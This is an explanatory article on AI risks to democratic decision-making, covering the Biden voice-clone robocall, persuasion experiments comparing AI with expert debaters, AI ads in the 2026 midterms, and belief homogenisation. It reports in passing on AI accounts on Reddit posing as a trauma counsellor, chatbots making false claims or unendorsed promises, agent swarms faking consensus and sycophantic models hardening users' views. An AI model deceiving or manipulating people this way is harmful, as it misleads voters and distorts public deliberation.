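# How advanced AI could weaken democratic decision-making, and how to choose among governance responses

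## What democratic decisions require, and where AI enters

In a democracy, the people hold political power and exercise it mainly by voting for representatives or, in a referendum, directly on a question. Citizens also form opinions, argue with each other, write to officials, and hold those officials to account in court, through protest or at the next election. They do nearly all of this through language. Advanced AI, meaning general-purpose AI systems at or beyond the level of the strongest models of 2026, can produce language cheaply and in almost any quantity. It can also do a growing share of the work that governments and employers once needed people to do. Researchers in political science and AI safety study how such systems could weaken the way democracies decide, and which countermeasures deserve money and attention first.

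### The New Hampshire robocalls

On the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters got a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The voice used one of Biden's pet phrases, "what a bunch of malarkey", and told them to save their vote for November, although voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in the general election. The best account is the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), in which the US telecommunications regulator fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant who wrote the script. An acquaintance turned the script into audio with commercial voice-cloning software, for $150. Kramer then had the calls display the phone number of a former state Democratic Party chair who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. The League of Women Voters, a civic group that later sued him,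 put the time from creating the message to sending it at 36 hours.

The number of people the New Hampshire robocall reached is less clear than most retellings suggest. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, working draft, March 2026) estimates 25,000 voters. That number probably comes from the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024), which included a call-monitoring firm's early estimate of 5,000 to 25,000 calls made, not voters reached. A task force of state attorneys general wrote that it had reviewed more than 20,000 calls from the faked number, according to Spectrum News 13's *50 state attorneys general send warning letter to New Hampshire robocaller* (2024). The company whose equipment placed the calls told the FCC that there were 9,581, which is the best documented figure.

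The robocall had little success as an attack on the primary. Within minutes, puzzled recipients began calling the displayed number, and its owner spent that night and the next day telling people the message was false. Reporters picked up the story almost immediately. By 6 February the Attorney General's office had traced the calls to a company in Texas, and on 8 February the FCC confirmed that existing robocall law covers AI-generated voices. Biden was not on the ballot but won as a write-in (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden on all charges*). No one knows how many people stayed home because of the call.

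Attempts to punish the caller were less successful. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, charging $1,000 for each of the 3,000 calls it verified and then doubling the total. In 2025 a jury acquitted him of all 22 criminal charges, after his lawyers argued that the state's voter suppression law did not apply because the national party had not sanctioned the primary. A federal court then ordered him to pay $22,500 to three voters. He told reporters he would pay neither the fine nor the court award, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

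All of this describes one deceptive act, with a false statement, identifiable victims and a culprit, and it left the decision procedure intact. People voted, officials counted the votes, and the correction was public before the polls opened. A decision procedure is damaged when it keeps running but either its results no longer follow from what citizens think or citizens can no longer correct a bad result.

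That kind of damage can happen without anyone lying. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give the example of a government agency that invites public comments on a proposed rule and checks every commenter's identity, so that fake people cannot take part. Staff have always read a long, well-argued letter as a sign that its writer knows and cares about the subject. Once everyone drafts letters with AI, that inference fails, and the agency misreads the public even though every letter is genuine and admissible.

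Enough deceptive acts can together cause procedural damage. Kramer spent $150 on his recording, while the response took the time of a state election unit, a federal regulator and a task force of attorneys general. A few such incidents a year are a nuisance, but a few thousand would overwhelm investigators, and voters might reasonably stop believing any call about an election, including calls that correct a fake.

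### What deliberation and collective choice need

Deliberation is the exchange of reasons and information through which citizens and officials form and revise their views before deciding. Collective choice is any procedure, such as an election, a referendum or a legislative vote, that turns many people's views into one decision. Theorists of deliberative democracy hold that a good decision needs both. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes this idea as good decisions coming from public debate, not just from adding up preferences.

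For deliberation, people need accurate information, and they need to do some of the thinking themselves. When a thousand voters each make their own mistakes, the mistakes point in different directions and partly cancel in the count, but counting corrects nothing if all thousand took the same wrong answer from the same source. People who deliberate influence each other all the time, but their thinking is still independent if their errors have different origins, which makes it likely that someone will object.

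Collective choice needs fair aggregation, which means that everyone entitled to take part can do so, each person counts once, and the count is honest. Kramer's calls acted on voters' information, but they targeted the count, which would have left out some Democrats.

Most government happens between elections, so officials must be able to read what the public sends them and tell widespread complaints from merely loud ones. People who lose out from a decision need to learn the reasons for it and have somewhere to contest it. Governments must also depend on their citizens. A government that needs its citizens' taxes, labour and consent suffers if it ignores them. Without that dependence, the other requirements rest on the goodwill of whoever is in office.

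### The governance loop

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues arrange these requirements in a three-stage cycle, the governance loop. They borrow from political scientists of the 1960s who described government as a system for processing information. In the input stage, citizens and groups send demands and information to institutions by voting, commenting, suing, petitioning or protesting. In the processing stage, legislatures, courts and agencies combine and prioritise these inputs and reach decisions. In the feedback stage, they report those decisions in a form that people can understand, dispute and use when they next take part.

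When a city council wants to close a bus route, for example, riders speak at a hearing. The council weighs their testimony against the budget, votes, and publishes its decision with its reasons. Riders who think the reasons are bad can appeal or vote against the councillors, which provides new input. The links between the stages matter as much as the stages. If nobody on the council had read the testimony, the loop would be broken even if the hearing was full and the published decision was clear. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concede that the model is a simplification, because real institutions often carry out two stages at once.

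The loop is supposed to protect what the paper calls "collective self-determination", defined as "a society's capacity to form shared judgments about common problems" and to act on those judgments through accountable institutions. This capacity has a social part, in which citizens form, contest and revise beliefs without systematic distortion, and a political part, in which institutions register those beliefs, turn them into decisions and answer for the results. A risk falls under the definition if it degrades either part or weakens the connection between them. The paper places seven failure modes around the loop, ranging from a narrowing of public debate to the concentration of power.

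None of this requires an AI system to malfunction. Alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, would help with some of the seven failure modes, such as when an official cannot tell whether a system's stated reasons are its real ones. It does little about large numbers of polite, accurate AI-written letters. In other cases alignment training contributes to the problem, because a model trained to satisfy its users tends to agree with them.

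The definition is so wide that lobbying and partisan television would also count as distortions, and nobody has a clear account of what undistorted public opinion would look like. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues partly address this problem by arguing that institutions already favour organised and wealthy groups, and that AI can make this worse by changing how hard it is to participate, get attention and carry out oversight. This comparative claim is more useful because it can in principle be shown to be false, by checking whether a particular channel works worse with AI than it did before.

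A different division comes from Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Advanced AI Systems on Democracy*, who sort effects by what they touch and not by where in the loop they occur. The fullest definitions are in the preprint, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues' *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*

- Epistemic effects bear on citizens' ability to make informed choices about representatives and policies. Misinformation belongs here, and so does automated fact-checking.
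- Material effects bear on the machinery of democracy. Someone might use AI to swamp an election office or disenfranchise voters, or to tell citizens accurately what their rights are.
- Foundational effects bear on the principles underneath, such as accountability, equality and freedom from surveillance. They are slower and more diffuse, and they can build up out of the other two.

Summerfield and colleagues pair every threat with an opportunity, which usefully corrects a framework built only around failures. The categories overlap, since the New Hampshire calls, for example, used an epistemic method for a material aim.

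### Distorted information and shifted power

Both frameworks mix two kinds of argument that are worth keeping apart. In distortion arguments, AI corrupts the information on which citizens or officials act, but the balance of power stays the same because officials still need votes and cooperation. In power arguments, AI changes that balance. If AI can do what rulers used to need people for, rulers lose less by ignoring those people.

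*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the historical background to the power arguments. Industrialisation gathered workers in cities, where they could organise and strike, and modern states came to rely on ordinary people's taxes and willingness to fight. Historians disagree about which of these developments caused democracy, if any single one did, but together they gave citizens many ways to exert pressure by refusing to cooperate. A technology that could replace workers and soldiers would weaken that pressure.

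If every citizen were well informed, thought independently and never encountered faked content, the distortion arguments about citizens would no longer apply, but the power arguments still would, because a government can ignore even a perfectly informed public if it does not need that public. Manipulating voters is only worth the trouble while votes still decide something, so a wave of election fakery is evidence that elections still matter.

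The two families of arguments also require different evidence and remedies. Researchers can already test distortion by showing people AI-written messages and measuring what changes, or by counting what an agency receives. For the power arguments, they have to rely on historical comparisons and forecasts of what AI will be able to replace, which leave more room for error. Better fact-checking or identity checks would address some distortion arguments but do almost nothing about a loss of bargaining power. The two problems can still reinforce each other, since a group that controls what people believe is well placed to gain more power.

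### AI systems in late 2026, and what may follow

The Biden message was a recording that played the same words to everyone who picked up and could not answer questions. In late 2026 an AI system can hold a long conversation by text or voice, draw on earlier conversations with the same person and change its approach when the person objects. AI systems also work as agents, pursuing a goal over many steps on a user's behalf by browsing websites, filling in forms and sending messages. Writing a thousand different, competent letters to a regulator with AI takes little more effort than writing one. In 2024, Summerfield and colleagues already put ChatGPT's output at more than 100 billion words a day. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that groups of agents can now coordinate among themselves, infiltrate online communities and fabricate the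 appearance of a consensus. The same abilities also let someone with poor English send a clear complaint to the housing office.

Many of the larger worries concern AI systems that do not exist yet. Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A person's timelines are the probabilities they assign to its arrival by various dates, such as 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2045. Power arguments depend heavily on timelines, because a government needs its citizens until machines can do most of what citizens do. Distortion arguments depend on timelines much less. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say their mechanisms require only the changes in cost already under way, not full automation of human work, though they expect all of the mechanisms to intensify as AI improves.

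### Why weakened institutions would govern AI worse

Rules for AI are made through the same process as other rules. Somebody must report harms, a legislature or agency must decide how much risk is acceptable and what developers must disclose, and somebody must enforce the result. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues therefore argue that damage to democratic institutions is also a safety problem. If AI erodes public agreement and regulatory enforcement, society loses some of its ability to respond to more dangerous AI later. For example, an agency whose staff are overwhelmed by machine-written comments on a proposed AI rule will take longer to finish the rule and understand less of what people told it.

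Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that even very good alignment would not resolve the issue by itself, because someone still has to choose what the systems are aligned to and verify that developers comply, and this is a job for working institutions. Their argument seems right, but it shows only that alignment needs institutions, not that today's institutions are close to failing at the job.

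The other reply is that societies adapt. They adapted to the printing press and the internet, mostly without a plan, and people who try to get ahead of such changes tend to overrate their foresight. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues respond that societies may now have years to adapt rather than decades, and that AI may wear down the institutional capacity that adaptation relies on. This capacity is the staff, expertise, information, money and legal authority that let an institution decide well and carry out its decisions.

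The total loss depends on a number that their argument leaves open. Suppose that each unit of lost capacity leads, through weaker AI rules, to a further *k* units of loss. If *k* is below 1, the total levels off at 1/(1 − *k*) times the original loss, so a *k* of 0.5 doubles it. If *k* is 1 or more, the loss keeps growing until something outside the cycle interrupts it. The argument gives good reason to think *k* is above zero, which would make institutional damage worse than it first looks, but it does not show that *k* reaches 1, as a spiral would require.

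The New Hampshire case offers a little evidence for the adaptation view, because the FCC took 18 days to bring cloned voices under a 1991 telephone law. Its later record is more mixed, since it was working on further AI rules when Donald Trump won the presidency and has since shown signs of moving towards looser regulation, as Ramer reported. That shift looks like the result of an ordinary change of government rather than damage done by AI, and any estimate of *k* would have to distinguish the two.

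## AI persuasion: results in experiments and in elections

Of the ways AI might distort democratic decisions, persuasion is the easiest to test, and researchers have now tested it on tens of thousands of people. In text chats with willing strangers, the strongest AI systems change opinions more than the best human persuaders recruited to compete with them. But campaigns that used AI in the November 2026 US midterm elections have shown little benefit from it. Very few voters will talk to a campaign's chatbot, which helps explain the difference.

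The Oxford researcher Simon (2026) separates persuasion from manipulation in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Persuasion changes minds by giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation gets around their judgement by deceiving them. Kramer's robocall was manipulation because it relied on a copied voice and a false claim about voting. A chatbot that tells a voter what a candidate's tax plan would cost is persuading, even if the candidate pays for the chatbot. Deliberation consists largely of persuasion, so AI is not harmful merely because it persuades well. Whether it does harm depends largely on whether its claims are true and who gets to deploy it.

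### The earlier experiments

Until about 2025, AI and humans seemed about equally persuasive. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, cites a 2025 meta-analysis in which Hölbling and colleagues combined seven studies and found no significant difference between the two. Individual results varied widely, and *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that most of the variation came from the choice of model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

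In a 2025 experiment in *Science* that Simon describes, more than 42,000 people in Britain discussed political topics with 19 models, and their attitudes moved by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more effective than a static message, depending on the model. Models that included more facts in their answers were more persuasive. Tailoring the answers to a person's attitudes and demographics made little difference, although personalised targeting has long been a common worry about political technology.

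In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Lin and colleagues tested AI persuasion about candidates instead of policies. During election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the leading candidates. The conversations changed candidate preferences more than traditional video ads do, and facts and evidence again seemed to account for most of the effect, as Simon reports. Tadepalli puts the effects at several times those of typical political ads. Changing candidate preferences is a harder test than changing views on an unfamiliar policy question, because many voters already have a party. But the study measured what people said they preferred after a conversation that researchers had arranged.

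### AI against debaters and canvassers

None of this work established whether AI could beat skilled humans who were trying hard to win. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, supported the work, and several of its staff took part. The researchers registered their plans before collecting data, which made it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

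In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then matched them at random with an AI or a human, who argued for the position by text. Participants did not learn whether their partner was an AI or a human. The chats lasted a median of 14 minutes, and afterwards participants rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. An effect of 5 points means average agreement ended up 5 points higher than in the control group.

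The researchers tested the AI against four groups of people, three of them chosen for skill or experience. The first group was ordinary workers from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. For the second, the researchers ran a three-week tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against the AI. The third group was debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the policy positions they expected to argue best and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. The fourth group was canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. The ordinary workers could earn a £10 bonus, while each of the other groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

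| Human persuaders | Number | Effect over control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Adding the last two columns gives the AI's effect, about 13 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments, and none exceeded the AI's average. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group.

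Humans might still catch up by studying the winner, as board-game players have done. For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back and spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54 percent more checkable claims. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may have done nothing. The AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The starting figure is higher than the 4.6 in the table because it compares the debaters only with the AI conversations in their own experiment.)

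### The volume of information

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. To test whether these differences explained the AI's lead over the coached debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that had to write at a debater's pace and length, with targets of 92 seconds and 51 words. Under these limits the lead disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

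This experiment is the best evidence about the mechanism, because the researchers changed the AI's output and randomly assigned participants to each version. It cannot separate the effect of speed from that of length, since both changed together. The researchers think persuasion depends on the number of factual claims that reach the other person. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Participants also rated the slowed AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it, while their ratings of its warmth fell by less.

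Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between AI and humans. The correlation between claims and persuasion deserves less weight than the slowed-down test, because it rests on only 13 averages and persuaders who make more claims may differ in other ways. It is also unclear why making more claims would help. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that works on a particular person. People may also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

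If the AI's advantage comes from producing more words, it may shrink in speech. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, but people commonly talk at about 150, and a listener cannot take in 294 words in a second. An AI would therefore lose much of its speed advantage over a person on the telephone. No one has compared the two in speech with the same care, and a voice conveys things that text does not, so the text results are a poor guide to robocalls or doorstep conversations.

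### Accuracy

The same mechanism makes Simon's distinction between persuasion and manipulation harder to draw. The recipient can in principle inspect 37 claims made in 14 minutes, but at more than two a minute, hardly anyone would have time to.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the claims through an automated fact-checker that searched the web. Some models were more accurate on average than the human groups, and others were far less accurate. Participants could barely tell the difference, as the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up. False claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. Training models to be accurate may therefore do more for voters than advising them to be sceptical, and a campaign gives up little persuasive power by ignoring accuracy. Bayar (2026),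 in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, adds that campaign chatbots may make promises that the campaign does not endorse.

Experiments give some reason to doubt that telling people they are talking to an AI would weaken its arguments once a conversation has begun. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which every participant talked to a language model, but some believed their partner was human. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many considered an AI's opinion fixed, so they saw little point in arguing with it. However, one of the topics was whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and people may well react differently when a chatbot attacks their political party. A label might do more to discourage people from starting a conversation with an AI.

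### Donations and lasting effects

People can agree with a statement without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers about Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 between 2016 and 2023. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Average donations were 21 pence higher than in the control group among people who talked to the AI, and 7 pence higher among those who talked to a canvasser.

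Linch objects that donations of a fraction of a pound may not generalise to real giving, and the money was also a bonus that participants had only just received. Both sides faced the same low stakes, so the comparison between them holds for this task, but it is weak evidence about monthly donations or votes. Hackenburg and colleagues concede the point about stakes and cite earlier work in which information-heavy conversations, the kind that shifted attitudes most, were less effective at moving people to political action.

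Most of the effect on attitudes faded. The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had vanished when participants got a new £1 to give away about four and a half months later.

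A shift of 1.9 points after most of a year is still notable for one short chat, and it is hard to explain as participants saying what the researchers wanted to hear. For an election, timing matters more, because a conversation in the last week of a campaign could have nearly its full effect on the vote, while the effect of one in the spring would mostly have faded. It is unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

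### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

Tadepalli compares these results with the US midterms, where campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. The figure comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising. The group's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) put the total at $19.7 million in May, and its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) put it at just under $80 million, for at least 164 ads, in early September. After the election, Deck (2026) reported the final figure in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* and noted that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 percent of the ads.

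The total is probably too low, because the project's researchers found the ads through news reports, AI disclaimers and their own viewing, and more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). But the total also includes any ad "generated or enhanced" with AI, and most of it is the cost of showing ads to people. A television ad with an AI-made image of an opponent cannot answer a question or produce 37 claims tailored to an objection, so its failure would be little evidence about the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues tested.

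By most accounts the ads failed. After the vote, Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. That is the opinion of people who had just lost badly, and nobody has published a controlled measurement of the ads' effects. Most consultants have other uses for AI. In an industry survey described in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 59 percent used it at least weekly, but only 15 percent said that generating creative content was a valuable use.

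Tadepalli also argues from the polls that AI persuasion does not appear to be what moved voters in 2026. If AI messaging had changed minds late in the campaign, he reasons, the side that used it most should have done better than its polls predicted. Republicans did most of the AI ad spending, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

The polling gap gives little support to that conclusion. Republicans did 4 points worse than the polls predicted, but that gap combines any late effect of Republican AI ads with everything else that made the polls wrong. If the other errors alone would have produced a 5-point shortfall, the ads gained Republicans a point, and if they would have produced a 3-point shortfall, the ads lost them one. Nobody knows the size of those other errors to within a point. Pollsters misjudge who will turn out and who will answer the phone, and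 in 2020 they missed by about as much in the other direction. Any persuasion that happened before the last polls would also already be reflected in them, so it would not show up as an error.

The parties differed in more than their use of AI. Democrats mostly avoided AI ads and attacked Republicans for running them, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP's AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026). If those attacks worked, the ads did move voters, but against the side that paid for them. Some of the best-documented chatbots were also used by Democrats or their allies, so the same reasoning would count the Democrats' surprise result as a success for AI conversation, which would be a bad inference too. The polls do make a very large late effect unlikely, since a ten-point swing towards Republicans would have been hard to miss.

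### Campaign chatbots and the problem of reach

Campaign chatbots are closer to what the experiments tested. In Wisconsin's Supreme Court race, a Democratic-aligned group hired the company Convos to message more than a million voters, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. The text said it came from "a virtual assistant" and offered to answer questions about Chris Taylor, the candidate the group supported. Taylor won easily, Wisconsin Public Radio reported, but the chatbot's effect cannot be determined from a lopsided race with no comparison group.

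The reply rate is the more useful number. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7 percent of targeted voters responded to the chatbot, and 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. His source is CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a report on campaigns trying out the method, published days before the election. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), one vendor gave a higher reply rate of 5 to 10 percent, with 10 to 20 percent of those who replied exchanging ten or more texts. By the vendor's figures, between 0.5 and 2 percent of recipients have anything like a real conversation.

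A rough calculation connects these rates to the laboratory. If a share *r* of the targeted voters has a conversation, and each conversation shifts attitudes by *d* points on average, then the average shift among all targeted voters is

*r* × *d* = 0.017 × 13 ≈ 0.2 points.

This is 0.2 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. It does not mean that 0.2 percent of voters switched sides, and there is no fixed rate for converting points of agreement into votes. A shift that small could matter in a race decided by a few hundred votes, but in most races other events in the campaign would outweigh it.

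Even 0.2 is probably too high, because it treats every reply as a full 14-minute conversation. If we count only people who stayed for an hour, *r* is between 0.17 and 0.34 percent, and the average shift falls to between 0.02 and 0.04 points. People who answer a candidate's text may also already support the candidate, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage over humans was smaller among participants who already agreed with its position. If the campaign sends its texts many months before the vote, *d* is closer to 2 than to 13. The calculation leaves out people who read the message but never reply, who might be slightly persuaded or annoyed.

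The result changes most when voters start the conversation themselves. Suppose that 30 percent of voters ask an assistant they already use and trust about an election, and that its answers favor one side and shift those voters by only 3 points. The average shift across all voters is then 0.9 points, about four times what the campaign chatbot achieves even if it persuades as well as it did in the laboratory. Both inputs are invented, but the example shows why the number of voters an AI reaches can matter more than how strongly it persuades each one.

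If both sides use AI, the net shift is the difference between each side's reach multiplied by its shift per conversation, *r*₁*d*₁ − *r*₂*d*₂. With equal reach and equally good systems, it is zero. If one side's system produces a 13-point shift per conversation and the other's produces 8, and both reach 1.7 percent of voters, the first side gains less than 0.1 points. Rival campaigns may cancel each other out in the total even while individual voters move in both directions. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access would still leave power with the companies that supply the models, since they can decide which positions their systems will argue for.

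AI may make persuasion cheaper even where it does not make it much stronger. Simon reports an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A saving of a quarter to a half would be useful to a campaign, but it is much smaller than one might expect from the low price of generating text, because most of the money goes on getting people's attention.

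### Foreign influence operations

Foreign propagandists have fewer scruples than most political campaigns, but they have not had much more success with AI. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models, published in 2024. OpenAI rated five operations on the Breakout Scale, which uses six levels to measure how far an operation spreads beyond the accounts that started it, and none scored above 2. Many of the operators got no replies to their posts from anyone else, so they had ChatGPT write some.

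OpenAI could report only the operations it caught, and clumsy ones are presumably easier to catch. The report is also more than two years old and predates AI agents that can run many accounts with little supervision. It does fit the low reply rates in campaigns, since these operators could produce as much text as they liked and still failed to find an audience. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *Don't Panic Yet* gives the difficulty of reaching audiences as one reason AI affected the 2024 elections less than many people had predicted. Fake accounts can also do harm without persuading anyone, by making officials think that a position has public support.

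### Explaining the gap, and how to test the explanations

Simon, Tadepalli and Linch all accept the experimental results but doubt, for different reasons, that they carry over to the real world. Simon thinks it is harder to get someone's attention or shift a view they already hold than to be persuasive. Tadepalli puts more weight on who takes part in experiments, because people who sign up have already agreed to read long messages and, he suspects, do not hold their opinions very strongly. Hackenburg and colleagues share part of this worry, although the AI kept a significant lead in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined.

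Linch makes a broader claim about ability and defines persuasion more broadly, to include deception, building relationships and holding an audience's attention. On that definition, Linch's best guess is that current AI falls somewhere between the median human and the median professional. This guess is based more on the apparent lack of effects in the world than on contests over a narrow task. Linch also thinks experiments might underestimate AI, because ethics rules stop researchers from letting it lie. Researchers in Zurich ignored that limit when they secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. The accounts did better than about 98 percent of the forum's users. They also posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, so this was partly manipulation in Simon's sense. The forum's members had come there to be argued with, so again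 the AI did not have to win their attention first.

These explanations imply different values for *r* and *d*, and an experiment during a real campaign could measure both. The obvious design is to send a chatbot's texts to a random half of the voters on a list and survey everyone afterwards. But if attitudes have a standard deviation of 30 points, a researcher would have to survey about 350,000 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 points. The lack of visible effects in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that there were none, because observers would have missed an effect of the size that the calculation predicts.

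A cheaper design randomizes only the voters who reply, assigning the chatbot either to argue for the candidate or to discuss something neutral. Both groups then consist of people who answer campaign texts, so comparing them measures *d* for those people, and the reply rate gives *r*. About 1,600 completed surveys per group would be enough to detect a 3-point effect. A mailing the size of Wisconsin's, with a 1.7 percent reply rate, would produce about 17,000 conversations, so just under a fifth of those people would need to complete the survey.

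If *d* stayed near 13 points, Simon's account would look right, and anyone who could hold voters' attention would have a powerful tool. If it fell to 1 or 2 points, much of the effect measured in the laboratory would probably come from who volunteers for studies, as Tadepalli suspects. Linch's claim is about winning an audience in the first place, so it needs a different test. An AI-run account that built a large, loyal following from scratch, without a famous name or a big advertising budget, would be good evidence against it.

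## Many citizens relying on the same few AI systems

AI can change what citizens think even when nobody is using it to persuade them. People ask AI assistants political questions, and most of those assistants run on models from a few companies. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe two risks. In belief homogenisation, people who rely on similar models end up expressing a narrower range of views. In belief reinforcement, an assistant that tends to agree with its user makes the user's existing views harder to change. Both can happen at once, since people can become more certain of opposing opinions while defending them in the same stock phrases.

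Experiments so far show that AI makes people's writing more alike, but whether it does the same to their beliefs is less clear. Researchers disagree about whether agreeable chatbots harden opinions, and the broadest experiment found that an ordinary chatbot weakens people's initial leanings.

### How many people ask

In a mid-October 2026 survey, 8 percent of US adults said they were using chatbots to find information about the midterms (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). In Britain, an AI Security Institute survey estimated that up to 13 percent of eligible voters had used a chatbot in 2024 to find information relevant to their vote. The surveys asked different questions, so the lower American figure does not mean that use has fallen. Few people rely on chatbots alone. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found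 that 10 percent of people across its international survey get news from chatbots each week, but only 1 percent call them their main source.

These figures leave out people who see AI answers without looking for them. About 60 percent of US adults say they read the AI summaries above search results, according to Pew figures in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026).

Most people who bring politics to a chatbot want to learn something. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 248,935 political messages from public collections of chatbot conversations. Users wanted information or an explanation in 64.7 percent of them and help with writing in 13.0 percent.

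### The Condorcet jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a result that helps explain why a shared source could matter. His jury theorem makes four assumptions:

- Voters choose between two options, and one of them is correct.
- Each voter has the same probability *p* of choosing correctly, and *p* is above one half.
- Voters' errors are independent, so one person's mistake does not make anyone else's more likely.
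- The number of voters, *n*, is odd, and the majority wins.

Under these assumptions a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as *n* grows. The exact probability is the sum of

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. If *p* is below one half, the theorem runs in reverse and larger groups do worse.

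The table starts with 101 voters who are each right 55 percent of the time. It shows what happens when some of them copy a source instead of thinking for themselves.

| Voters who copy | Accuracy of source | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84% |
| 8 | 55% | 78% |
| 20 | 55% | 59% |
| 40 | 55% | 55% |
| 20, split evenly among four independent sources | 55% each | 77% |
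| 20 | 90% | 91% |

The 59 percent comes from two cases. If the source is right, the 20 voters who follow it vote correctly, and only 31 of the other 81 need to be right, which is almost certain. If it is wrong, 51 of those 81 need to be right, which happens about 9 percent of the time. Weighting the cases by how often they occur gives 0.55 × 0.999 + 0.45 × 0.092 ≈ 0.59.

Shared advice can help or harm, depending on how accurate it is and how many people copy it. With 20 copiers, the source has to be right about 83 percent of the time for the group to benefit. The threshold is this high because the source has to be about as accurate as the whole majority voting independently, not just more accurate than the average voter. Someone who is right 55 percent of the time gains by copying a source that is right 60 percent of the time, but if 20 people do this, the majority's accuracy falls from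 84 to about 64 percent.

Large electorates are more fragile than the table suggests. When a share *s* of voters copies a wrong source, correct votes make up about (1 − *s*) × *p* of the total, which drops below half once *s* exceeds 1 − 1/(2*p*). For *p* = 0.55 that threshold is about 9 percent, so in an electorate of millions, a source copied by a larger share of voters would decide the result by itself. Few people copy an answer outright, and different chatbots make different mistakes, so the closeness of this threshold to Pew's 8 percent does not mean that chatbots are about to decide elections.

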